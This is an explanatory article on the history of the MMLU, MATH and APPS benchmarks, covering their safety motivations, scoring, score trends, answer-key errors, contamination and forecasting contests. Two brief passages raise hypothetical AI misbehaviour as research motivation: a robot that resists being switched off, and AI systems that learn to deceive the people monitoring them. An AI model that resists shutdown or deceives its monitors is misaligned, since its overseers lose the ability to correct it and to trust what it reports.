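# Dan Hendrycks's MMLU, MATH and APPS benchmarks and what they showed about AI progress

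## Why a safety researcher built tests of general ability

MMLU, MATH and APPS are tests for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work with text. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, released them with co-authors between September 2020 and May 2021. Collin Burns, Steven Basart, Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt worked on all three. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, MATH is a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions, and APPS is a collection of programming exercises. AI companies later used the scores, especially on MMLU and MATH, to compare their models. Hendrycks worked in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and it is not obvious how an exam in algebra or contract law contributes to that field.

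### Models, benchmarks and saturation

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that the training process adjusts to improve the predictions. OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in 2020. Programmers do not write a model's abilities into it one by one, so a developer who wants to know whether it can do arithmetic has to test it.

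A benchmark makes that trial repeatable. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so two laboratories can test different models on the same questions and compare the results. Most benchmarks have a training set, which models may learn from, and a test set, which the makers reserve for scoring. The two are kept separate because a model that has already seen the test questions, like a student who has seen the exam, can get full marks without understanding any of it. This separation is hard to maintain with language models, because they learn from so much of the public internet that test questions or answers can turn up in their training data. Researchers call this contamination, and it can inflate a score.

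Before GPT-3, researchers usually took a general model and trained it further on a benchmark's own training set, which is called fine-tuning. GPT-3 made it practical to use few-shot prompting instead, where the tester puts a few solved examples before the question in the model's input and leaves the model unchanged. A benchmark used this way needs hardly any training set, so its makers can include subjects for which nobody has thousands of practice questions.

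A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer separates them. That maximum is often below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes. After saturation, a slightly better model and a much better one get nearly the same score, so scores level off even if models keep improving.

Models had just caught up with people on two language benchmarks in a row. The first, GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), came out in 2018 and combined scores on a range of language tasks into a single number. A little over a year later, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues reported in *SuperGLUE* (2019) that models had overtaken non-expert humans on GLUE, and they offered a harder set of tasks to replace it. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced MMLU, reported that the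 best SuperGLUE scores were also essentially human-level by September 2020. Models were also approaching human performance on several tests of common sense, some of them less than a year old.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of general-purpose benchmarks, describes GLUE and SuperGLUE as the field's accepted marker of general progress. It objects that their makers encouraged readers to treat success on particular tasks as progress towards general language understanding. When models match human scores on such a benchmark, either they understand language about as well as people do or the benchmark measures something narrower. Hendrycks and colleagues took the second view, writing that models were still well below people in language understanding as a whole. They also noted that models had trained on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and numerous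 websites, while existing benchmarks tested very little of the specialised knowledge in those sources. A saturated test could therefore miss gaps in a model's understanding as well as much of what it had learned.

### Hendrycks before MMLU

Hendrycks's first paper had nothing to do with safety. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed a new activation function, the small formula that sets how much of a signal each artificial neuron passes on. A common choice, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns every negative number into zero, which makes a sharp corner at zero. The GELU rounds the corner off. It multiplies the input x by Φ(x), the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below x:

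GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

The formula turns an input of 1 into about 0.84 and an input of −1 into about −0.16. Large positive inputs stay almost unchanged, while large negative ones become almost zero. Hendrycks and his co-author, Kevin Gimpel of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, found improvements on every vision, language and speech task they tried. The formula spread widely, and *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), a paper on game-playing networks, lists the language models BERT and GPT as the formula's most notable applications.

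In September 2024 Hendrycks said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*) that he came up with the GELU in the first week of his first internship. He had wanted to show that he could do ordinary research before "the safety stuff". He offered an intuition for why the GELU works (smooth transitions tend to beat sharp ones) but no real theory, and did not think one necessary. He had trained in image recognition, where people judged a method by its score, and he still described himself as that kind of researcher.

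He took the habit into safety work. Over the next three years, he published with Gimpel, Thomas Dietterich, Mantas Mazeika, Basart, Song, Steinhardt and others on anomaly detection, which means noticing when a network is misclassifying an input or facing one unlike its training data. They also published on robustness, measuring how much image classifiers degrade when pictures are corrupted. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the need for robustness with stop signs, which a self-driving car may encounter tilted, half hidden or printed on a shirt. It describes anomaly detectors as a way to warn a human operator that something has gone wrong.

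The move to language came in August 2020 with the ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) described in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It holds more than 130,000 examples, some 96,000 of them for training, and measures whether a model can predict moral judgements that most people share. The examples fall under five headings:

- For justice, the model decides whether a reason for treating someone differently is reasonable, or whether a person deserves what a sentence claims.
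- For virtue ethics, it decides whether a character trait fits a scene.
- Deontology, the ethics of duties, covers excuses for refusing a request and the responsibilities that go with a role.
- For utilitarianism, it ranks two scenarios by how pleasant they would be.
- For commonsense morality, it decides whether a narrator has done something clearly wrong.

Paid crowdworkers wrote most of the scenarios, and other workers relabelled them so that the group could throw out any they disagreed on. The longer commonsense cases came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The group kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. It deliberately left moral dilemmas for other researchers.

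Scores were low, though well above the 24.2% expected from guessing. The best model averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test set and 47.9% on a harder one, which the group had filtered to reduce superficial clues. Some errors were strange. One model, trained to rate how pleasant situations are, rated winning $100,000 as slightly more pleasant than winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a severe car accident.

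The stated purpose was alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a system that takes a request too literally, as happened with King Midas's wish, and a robot that stops people from switching it off because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were off. They hoped that a good model of human values might eventually guard against both.

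### From moral questions to exams

Hendrycks said in 2024 that MMLU grew out of this work. Models were starting to do acceptably on ETHICS, so he looked for harder ethical material and thought of tort and criminal law. The legal questions proved difficult for the models. He then decided to add nearly every kind of exam people sit, and the group spent about a month copying questions into a dataset. While publishing it, they noticed that models did much worse in science and mathematics than in other subjects, which led them to competition problems and the MATH benchmark. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that language researchers disliked MMLU at first because they expected it to reward memorising the internet over learning English better.

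Much of this account agrees with what the group published at the time. The ETHICS paper proposed tests of legal knowledge as future work, and one of the MMLU subjects, Moral Scenarios, takes its questions from ETHICS. Nine of GPT-3's ten weakest MMLU subjects were calculation-heavy science or mathematics subjects. The first step of the account fits less well. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that models were "still well below the performance ceiling" on ETHICS, and MMLU followed only a month later, so the legal questions can hardly have been a response to models beating ETHICS. Perhaps Hendrycks had early signs of progress in mind. His first-person account also makes the work sound more solitary than it was. According to the MMLU paper, graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand.

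### The reasons given at the time

The MMLU paper's main reason for a new benchmark is that models had exhausted earlier ones, but it also raises two safety concerns. The first is that GPT-3 scored close to chance on subjects such as law and morality. Hendrycks and colleagues found this worrying because a system must understand rules in order to follow them. They called high scores on these tasks crucial for aligning future systems with human values, and urged researchers to raise them. The second concern is that GPT-3's confidence was not a reliable guide to when it was wrong. In some subjects its average confidence differed from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points. This is the old problem of anomaly detection in a new setting, since people who rely on a model need to know when to overrule it.

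Safety is less prominent in the MATH paper. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) present mathematics as a test of problem-solving, note that few language benchmarks remain unsolved, and supply extra training material to help models improve. The only harm they discuss is cheating on homework and exams. In a checklist at the end, however, they say they intend the dataset to help others "better forecast reasoning capabilities".

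Forecasting is more central to APPS, the Automated Programming Progress Standard. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues observed that programs that write programs could one day produce malicious code and automate jobs, so they thought it essential to begin tracking this ability. They wanted the benchmark to give "foresight" about later models. They also complained that tests on which models still did much worse than people had become hard to find.

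None of the three papers mentions catastrophic risk from AI, though there are traces of that concern in the funding of Hendrycks's work at the time. A fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, supported him while he worked on ETHICS and MMLU, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for the ETHICS dataset. The argument connecting general tests with severe harm appeared in print only in September 2021, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Hendrycks wrote with Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Steinhardt. That paper cites Chernobyl and the Space Shuttle Challenger, emphasizes long-term risks and rare but extreme ones, and discusses AI systems that might help with weapons research or learn to deceive the people monitoring them.

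### The safety case for measurement

People can make a model safer if they know what it can do, Hendrycks and colleagues reason. This was easy to know for early systems, since a network trained on handwritten digits could do little except classify them, but it is harder for large language models. The researchers point out that GPT-3 gained the ability to do arithmetic as it grew, though nobody had explicitly trained it to, and that users of an image system discovered after its release that adding a few words to a request made the pictures markedly better. If new abilities can appear unexpectedly, precautions designed for last year's model may not suit this year's. The researchers therefore call for work on measuring present abilities and extrapolating future ones. That requires tests that current models mostly fail, because a benchmark on which models already score near the maximum can't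 show how quickly the next ones improve.

This supports hard tests in general better than it supports these three. *Unsolved Problems* most directly calls for a collection of tests for hazards, such as the ability to carry out malicious instructions or write convincing falsehoods. A rising MMLU score is a sign that something has changed, but it does not measure whether a model could help make a virus. Hendrycks's later work reflects this difference. In a later profile, AI2050's *Community Perspective*, he describes a test in which virology students from Harvard and MIT photograph their lab benches and ask a model what to do next.

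He also wanted numbers because academics, he told The Cognitive Revolution, had "a very strong preference for underclaiming". He said they punished colleagues for overstating what AI could do but not for understating it, and he traced this habit to the "AI winter", the period of disappointment that followed the field's earlier promises. For example, models could already predict that a lit match on a pile of leaves might start a fire, but he estimated that until about 2023 a researcher who said models had common sense could expect to be attacked for it. He thought this was one reason OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT surprised the world.

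This is one participant's recollection, and he offered no survey or count to support it. Still, models quickly exhausted GLUE and SuperGLUE, which suggests that benchmark makers kept underestimating how quickly models would improve. Hendrycks and his colleagues could be cautious too. They concluded in the MATH paper that, if trends continued, larger versions of existing models would not solve its problems in the foreseeable future.

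## MMLU, a knowledge exam that became a standard headline score

MMLU has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free material online, such as practice papers for the United States Medical Licensing Examination and the Graduate Record Examination, which many American graduate schools use for admissions. Other questions came from undergraduate courses and quizzes for readers of Oxford University Press books. Some subjects appear at several levels. High school psychology, for example, resembles an Advanced Placement exam, while professional psychology draws on practice questions for a psychologists' licensing exam.

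Nearly nine-tenths of the questions are in the test set, which has at least 100 for each subject. MMLU has no large training set because it relies on few-shot prompting. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that fewer than 5,000 questions exist for the American multistate bar exam, too few to teach a model all of the law.

### How the scoring works

One of the easier questions runs roughly as follows:

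> The list 25, 26, …, 100 contains how many numbers?
> (A) 75  (B) 76  (C) 22  (D) 23

The answer is B, because the list includes both 25 and 100. Anyone who only subtracts 25 from 100 will choose option A. One of the harder questions, on medicine, is about a man with abnormal blood tests after thyroid surgery, and the test-taker has to identify which damaged vessel explains them.

To put a question to a model, the tester writes a line naming the subject, then five solved questions (the same five for every model), then the new question followed by "Answer:". The tester compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next letter and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. A model that guesses at random will average 25%.

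Scoring a model by the letter it picks takes little effort and leaves no doubt about which answer it gave, but it also tests whether the model can match an answer to its letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports that a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla beat chance only when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers instead of the letters. A score near 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options, can therefore understate a model's knowledge.

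### The first results

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 in four sizes. The three smaller versions, with up to 13 billion parameters, scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what guessing would produce. The largest scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA, which had 11 billion parameters but had already been trained on other question-and-answer datasets, scored 48.9%, so size was clearly not the only thing that mattered. Paid online workers without special expertise scored 34.5%.

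GPT-3's scores varied oddly by subject. It scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, and 47.4% on college medicine but 29.9% on elementary mathematics. It could spell out the mnemonic for the order of arithmetic operations, yet it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Asked how many chromosomes a human body cell contains, it chose 23 with 97.5% confidence, when the answer is 46, or 23 pairs. Specialised training did not easily fill such gaps. The group trained RoBERTa, a smaller model, on about 2,000 extra law questions and 1.6 million summaries of legal cases, but it scored only 36.1% on professional law.

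To measure how far models had to go, the group estimated how well experts would score on MMLU. For each exam behind the questions, they looked for the 95th-percentile score among human test-takers, which was about 87% for the medical licensing exam. Where they couldn't find one, they made what they called "an educated guess". Combining the subjects gave an expert-level baseline of 89.8%, though the method is too rough to justify the decimal place. The baseline represents a panel of specialists rather than any one person, with a strong bar candidate answering the law questions, a strong calculus pupil answering the calculus questions, and so on. In 2024 Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that he thought models were already better at MMLU than any individual human.

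On this scale, GPT-3 had covered a little under a third of the distance from guessing to the baseline:

(43.9 − 25) / (89.8 − 25) = 18.9 / 64.8 ≈ 29%

### From Gopher to Gemini

DeepMind, then Google's sister company, adopted the test early. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues evaluated the company's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher on 152 tasks, 57 of which were MMLU subjects. Gopher averaged 60.0% on MMLU. Three months later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported 67.6% for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model a quarter of Gopher's size. This was already more than forecasters had expected for mid-2023. Chinchilla also passed 90% in four subjects, including sociology and international law.

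The next jump was larger. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4, which put GPT-4 95% of the way from random guessing to the expert-level baseline. Later that year, Google's *Gemini* (2023) reported a score of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra and called it the first model to achieve human-expert performance on MMLU. It beat the baseline by about a quarter of a percentage point, a small margin given that part of the baseline is a guess.

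Google had also tested its model differently. For each question, Gemini Ultra wrote several chains of thought, such as 8 or 32, each with intermediate reasoning before a final answer. If enough of them agreed, Google counted the answer they shared. Otherwise it used the answer the model rated most likely without writing out any reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement using MMLU's validation questions, which are separate from the test set.

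OpenAI's 86.4% for GPT-4 came from the ordinary method, which gives the model five solved examples. Mai and Liang note in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% that way, 2.7 points behind GPT-4, whereas Google's headline comparison put it 3.6 points ahead. Google's more elaborate procedure was not improper, but it meant that the two headline scores could not be used to tell which model knew more.

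### Stanford runs the exam again

Mai and Liang found other obstacles to comparing scores. Companies often left out the exact wording of their prompts, and some tested versions of their models that outsiders could not use. Google reported 71.8% for the smaller Gemini Pro, while outside researchers got 65.2%.

To fix this, they reran MMLU on many models using HELM, Stanford's open evaluation system. They used all 57 subjects, the same five examples for each subject and, where possible, identical prompts, and they published every prompt and answer. Because some companies no longer let outsiders see a model's probabilities, they scored the answer letter the model wrote instead of the probability it gave each letter.

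| Model | Company's figure (%) | HELM (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 86.8 | 84.6 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version (OpenAI) | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn (Google) | 81.2 | 78.6 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters (Meta) | 79.5 | 79.3 | −0.2 |
| Claude 2.1 (Anthropic) | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (Google) | 71.8 | 70.0 | −1.8 |

Most of the differences are small, but they can change how the models rank. PaLM 2 led Llama 3 by 1.7 points in the companies' figures and trailed it on HELM. A lower HELM score doesn't prove that a company exaggerated, since the company may have tested a different version from the one it sold. Mai and Liang also couldn't make conditions perfectly equal. Claude 2 accepted only prompts in Anthropic's own format, and Claude 3 kept replying in full sentences until the researchers told it to give a single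 letter.

### Stuck below 90%, then past it

After GPT-4, scores hardly moved for more than a year. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) noted in *MMLU-Pro* that nearly all the leading models of early and mid-2024 scored between 86% and 87%. OpenAI's GPT-4o gained more than ten points on MATH but only one on MMLU.

In September 2024, Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that MMLU scores had stalled because models had not become much better in general since GPT-4, and that they hadn't because nobody had yet trained a much larger one. He said a model ten times larger might get into "the 90% region", and that the benchmark would be saturated at around that point.

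OpenAI's o1 models appeared the same month and passed 90%. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, lists 92.3% for an early version called o1-preview and 90.8% for o1 itself, against 88.0% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of its test code and results, puts o1 ahead instead, with 91.8% to o1-preview's 90.8%. OpenAI did not say how large o1 was. It attributed the improvement to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, which had taught the model to reason at length before answering. It also found that o1 did better when it had more time to think.

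Making models larger may have been another way to reach this score. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and it scored 90.8% without o1's kind of reasoning. *OpenAI Replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 Family Plus o3 and o4-mini*, from DeepLearning.AI, described it as the company's largest and most costly model. But GPT-4.1, which was presumably smaller, followed within months and scored 90.2%. Hendrycks had guessed that reaching the score would require a far larger model, and he seems to have been wrong.

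He was right about saturation. The highest MMLU score in OpenAI's collection is 93.3%, for its o3 model at the high reasoning setting. At the low setting, o3 scored 92.8%. The same change of setting raised its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 78.6% to 83.4%. More reasoning clearly made the model better at some tasks, but it barely changed the MMLU score. OpenAI stopped adding new models to the collection in July 2025.

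### Errors in the answer key

Part of the reason is that some MMLU questions have no right answer to find, or have the wrong one in the key. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, and called the result MMLU-Redux. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's test questions are faulty:

- In 1.42%, the answer key is wrong.
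- In 0.62%, none of the options is correct.
- In 1.54%, more than one option is correct.
- In 2.91%, the question or its options are unclear.

Virology was the worst subject. Of the 100 questions the experts checked, 57 were faulty and 33 had the wrong answer in the key. One keyed answer was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. Many of the errors were probably made in copying. In college chemistry, the last part of a multi-line question sometimes became option A, which pushed out the real option D. Virology has little effect on the total, however, because it supplies only 166 of about 14,000 test questions.

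The maximum score on MMLU depends on which faulty questions a model that knows everything would still get wrong. If it misses only the 1.42% with a wrong answer key, it scores about 98.6%. If it misses every faulty question, it scores 93.5%. The maximum is probably between the two, because a model can often work out what an unclear question means, and when two options are correct it may choose the one in the key. If it guessed on all the faulty questions, it would get about a quarter of them right and score 95.1%. At 93.3%, o3 was therefore between a fraction of a point and about five points below the maximum.

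### Did the models see the answers?

The other complaint about high scores is contamination, which Hendrycks and colleagues looked for in 2020. They reasoned that if GPT-3 had memorised the questions, it should have predicted their wording unusually well and also scored well on them. They found no link between how predictable a subject's questions were and how well GPT-3 scored on that subject. They also noted that most of their sources kept questions and answers on separate pages. OpenAI later compared 1,000 MMLU questions with GPT-4's training data and estimated that about 0.6% were contaminated.

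*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) shows an MMLU question that appeared almost word for word, with its answer, in the training data of Meta's Llama models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports contamination in 13.8% of a sample of 513 questions, and estimates that it raised scores by 3 to 5 points, depending on the field. Its highest figure, 66.7% for philosophy, may represent only six questions, because 513 questions spread over 57 subjects is about nine each. When the researchers reworded 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, the average score of six models fell by 7.0 points, and by 19.8 in law. Memorisation would explain this, but indirect wording can also make a question harder, especially in law, where exact phrasing matters a lot.

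Hendrycks rejected the charge in 2024, at least for the leading laboratories. He argued that if models had memorised the answers, their scores would be higher and wouldn't track difficulty, but models still struggled with the subjects that had troubled them two years earlier, such as professional law. This is a good argument against wholesale memorisation, but a weak one against a small amount of it. If a model could answer 90% of the questions in one subject and 70% in another, and had also memorised 14% of each, its scores would rise to about 91% and 74%, so it would still score lower on the harder subject.

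Gema and colleagues looked for memorisation in another way, by comparing how models did on faulty and sound questions. In professional law and formal logic, models matched the answer key on the faulty questions at least about as often as on the sound ones, which the researchers say may be evidence that the models had learned the key. But by the researchers' own count, 11 of the 18 faulty law questions and 9 of the 13 in formal logic had more than one correct option, so a model could match the key on many of them without having seen it.

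If contamination raises scores by 3 to 5 points, it can explain only a small part of the rise from 43.9% to above 90%, but it could easily explain the gap between two models that both score about 90%.

### A harder version, and what companies report now

Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro to distinguish between models again. They first discarded 5,886 MMLU questions that more than four of eight fairly small models answered correctly. They then added problems from science websites and two other datasets, and had GPT-4 Turbo write extra wrong options, so that most questions had ten options. Experts reviewed the results and removed bad questions, including some with errors inherited from MMLU, though Gema and colleagues found that other inherited errors remained. The final set has 12,032 questions.

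The new test separated models better. GPT-4o scored 72.6% and GPT-4 Turbo 63.7%, a gap of nine points, whereas their gap on MMLU was one point. Rewording the prompt changed scores by about 2 points, compared with 4 or 5 on MMLU. Reasoning also mattered more. Writing out a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score by 19 points, while on the original MMLU most models did better when they answered directly.

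MMLU-Pro did not stay difficult for long either. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had scored 90.1% on it, and that the testing company Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark from its index because leading models had largely mastered it.

Companies have moved on from MMLU at different speeds. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They ranked the benchmarks by a measure combining the number of developers and releases. MMLU-Pro came fourth and MMLU tenth. MMLU ranked first among models whose developers publish everything, but only 35th among closed models, which outsiders can use but not download. A translated version of MMLU still ranked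 eighth among closed models. The study leaves out the longer technical documents that accompany many releases, so a company may still run MMLU without advertising the result.

No single benchmark has taken over MMLU's old role. Baack and colleagues counted 231 benchmarks in the announcements, and 63.2% of them appeared in only one developer's announcements. Even the most popular, a 2025 mathematics competition, featured in fewer than half of the releases they analysed. They conclude that companies use the scores more to tell a story of progress than to allow comparison. Published criticism seems to have little effect on which benchmarks companies choose, and MMLU was in the top ten despite its known errors.

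Hendrycks had expected MMLU to remain useful for one purpose after saturation: showing how cheaply a model could reach a given score. OpenAI used it in much this way in April 2025, when it introduced GPT-4.1 nano, its fastest and cheapest model, and advertised the model's MMLU score of 80.1%.

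## MATH and APPS, tests of competition mathematics and programming

A model can guess from the options on MMLU, but it has to produce the answer itself on MATH and write a working program on APPS.

### Problems with one checkable answer

MATH stands for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics. Hendrycks and colleagues took its 12,500 problems from American school competitions and reserved 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The first questions on the AMC 8, a contest for younger students, are often level 1, while questions on the AIME, an invitational exam for much stronger students, are level 5.

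In one problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different groups of two he can choose. The answer is 7, because there are six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows. The textbook formula for choosing two things from six gives 15 because it counts the yellow marbles as different.

The model writes its final answer inside a box, and a program compares it with the answer key. The match must be exact, except for some differences in form, such as writing 0.5 for 1/2 or leaving out units. The program doesn't grade the working, so a model gets full marks for a right answer even if its reasoning was bad.

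The first models scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. The best was a version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, with 1.5 billion parameters and extra training in mathematics. The full-sized GPT-3, which saw only eight solved examples, scored 5.2%. Writing out a solution before answering lowered the best model's score from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because one early mistake led to errors in the steps that followed. A smaller GPT-2 got the final answer right only about 40% of the time, even when the group gave it the rest of the official solution.

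For comparison, six university students each had an hour to do 20 of the problems by hand. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and the others got 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. One of the two who scored 18 had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and made only small arithmetic errors. Each problem was worth five percentage points, so these scores are only a rough guide to human ability.

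### The estimate of 10^35 parameters

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to match the weakest student. They assumed a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of points. The scores of their smallest and largest GPT-2 models are enough to reproduce the result. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, a factor of 15, raised accuracy from 5.4% to 6.9%:

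points per tenfold increase = (6.9 − 5.4) / log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.28

tenfold increases needed to reach 40% = (40 − 6.9) / 1.28 ≈ 26

Starting from 1.5 billion and multiplying by ten 26 times gives about 10^35 parameters, which the paper called impractical.

The estimate was fragile because it extended a line across 26 tenfold increases in model size, based on models whose sizes spanned little more than one. Starting the line from the 0.3-billion-parameter model instead of the smallest changes the estimate to about 10^42 parameters. But no plausible line through these points gives a model anyone could build, and the paper concluded that strong results would need algorithmic breakthroughs.

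### What Minerva changed

On June 30, 2022, less than a year and a half later, Google announced Minerva, a model with 540 billion parameters (about 5 × 10^11) that scored 50.3% on MATH. According to *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), Google built it by training PaLM, its general language model, on a further 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Earlier collections of web text had often stripped out the formulas, but Google kept them.

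Minerva's prompt included four worked examples before each problem, and the model then wrote its own solution. Its highest scores came from writing many solutions to each problem (64 for the largest model and 256 for the smaller ones) and giving the most common answer. This majority vote helps because correct solutions all reach the same answer, while wrong ones tend to vary.

| Parameters | PaLM (%) | Minerva, one solution (%) | Minerva, majority vote (%) |
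|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 |
| 62 billion | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 |
| 540 billion | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 |

The mistaken assumption was that only model size would change. Technical training added about 25 points to the largest model's score, and voting added another 17. The smallest Minerva, with one solution per problem, beat a PaLM more than 60 times its size. Writing out the reasoning, which had hurt GPT-2's performance, could now help a model, as the MATH paper had suggested might happen once models were no longer misled by their own steps.

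Hendrycks and colleagues were right that increasing model size alone would not solve MATH. PaLM gained only 7.3 points from the 8-billion to the 540-billion version, and if that trend continued, a score of 40% would still require roughly 10^19 parameters. But they were wrong to expect that the missing ingredient would be hard to find. Others shared that expectation. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) wrote in *Minerva*, Google's announcement of the model, that people often thought such problems would require significant advances in model design, outside tools or a deeper change of approach. Minerva kept PaLM's design and had no calculator.

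Lewkowycz and colleagues read a sample of solutions by the 62-billion-parameter model and estimated that 8% of those with the right answer had faulty or incomplete reasoning. At level 5, the hardest level, the figure was 30%. These cases are too few to account for the jump from 6.9%, but they make the level 5 problems look easier than they were.

Minerva's developers also checked for contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems in training. They searched its mathematical web pages for the 100 problems on which its solutions agreed most strongly, and found none. Then they changed the wording or numbers in twenty problems that Minerva had solved, and saw no clear drop in accuracy. Both checks are small and apply only to Minerva. Some MATH problems are on the public web, so a model trained on different pages could have seen them.

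### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

The extrapolation to 10^35 was a remark in a paper, but Steinhardt's research group also commissioned formal forecasts in August 2021 through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best published score on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four dates. Forecasters assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores, so they could misjudge both the score and how confident to be.

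MATH and MMLU were two of the benchmarks. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a model can recognise what is happening in a video. The fourth is a robustness test, in which an attacker makes small changes to pictures to fool an image classifier.

The forecasters' central prediction for June 2022 was 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The results were 50.3% and 67.5%, both far into the tails of the forecast distributions. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected. Robustness improved more slowly, with the best result falling short of the predicted 70.4%. People worried about safety would have wanted the opposite pattern, although one robustness test is not much to generalise from.

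Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, a talk about the contest, discussed what people should and should not conclude from the MATH result. One reason for caution is that Google published Minerva on the day the forecasts came due, when the best previously published score that Lewkowycz and colleagues list was 6.9%. If Google had waited a day, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range they could enter, which made some of them seem more certain than they were.

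Neither point fully excuses the forecasts. Steinhardt had separately paid a forecasting group called Samotsvety, which faced no such limit, to predict the MATH score for 2026. Minerva's score of 50.3%, reached four years before that date, was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast. In 2021, Steinhardt had been surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected a score as high as 52% by 2025. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because models were nowhere near solving it.

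### The second round, and calculators

In July 2022 Steinhardt entered his own forecast, which he explained in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). He called this "a bit sketchy" because he would also be judging any ambiguous results. He and his students, including Burns, spent an hour listing what had made Minerva work and how much each ingredient could still be improved. They thought the most promising improvement was a better way to choose among the model's solutions. On at least 68% of problems, at least one of the 62-billion-parameter Minerva's 256 attempts reached the right answer with proper reasoning, but the majority vote picked the right answer on only 43%.

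| Central forecast for June 2023, as of July 2022 | MATH (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1 | 72.5 |
| Steinhardt | 73 | 82 |
| Actual result | 69.6 | 86.4 |

Extending the recent trend would again have given a poor forecast for MATH, but this time it would have been too high. Steinhardt calculated that scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month since the benchmark's release, a rate that would have taken them to 85.1% by June 2023. He assumed that progress would slow to about 60% of that rate, which made his forecast much closer to the actual result.

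Hypermind's MMLU forecast was poor for a reason Steinhardt pointed out at the time. Minerva scored 75.0% on MMLU's 19 science and mathematics subjects, against 54.9% for Chinchilla, which held the overall record of 67.5%. Without any new discoveries, using Minerva for those subjects and Chinchilla for the other 38 would have raised the record by (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 ≈ 6.7 points to 74.2%, which is higher than Hypermind's forecast for a year later.

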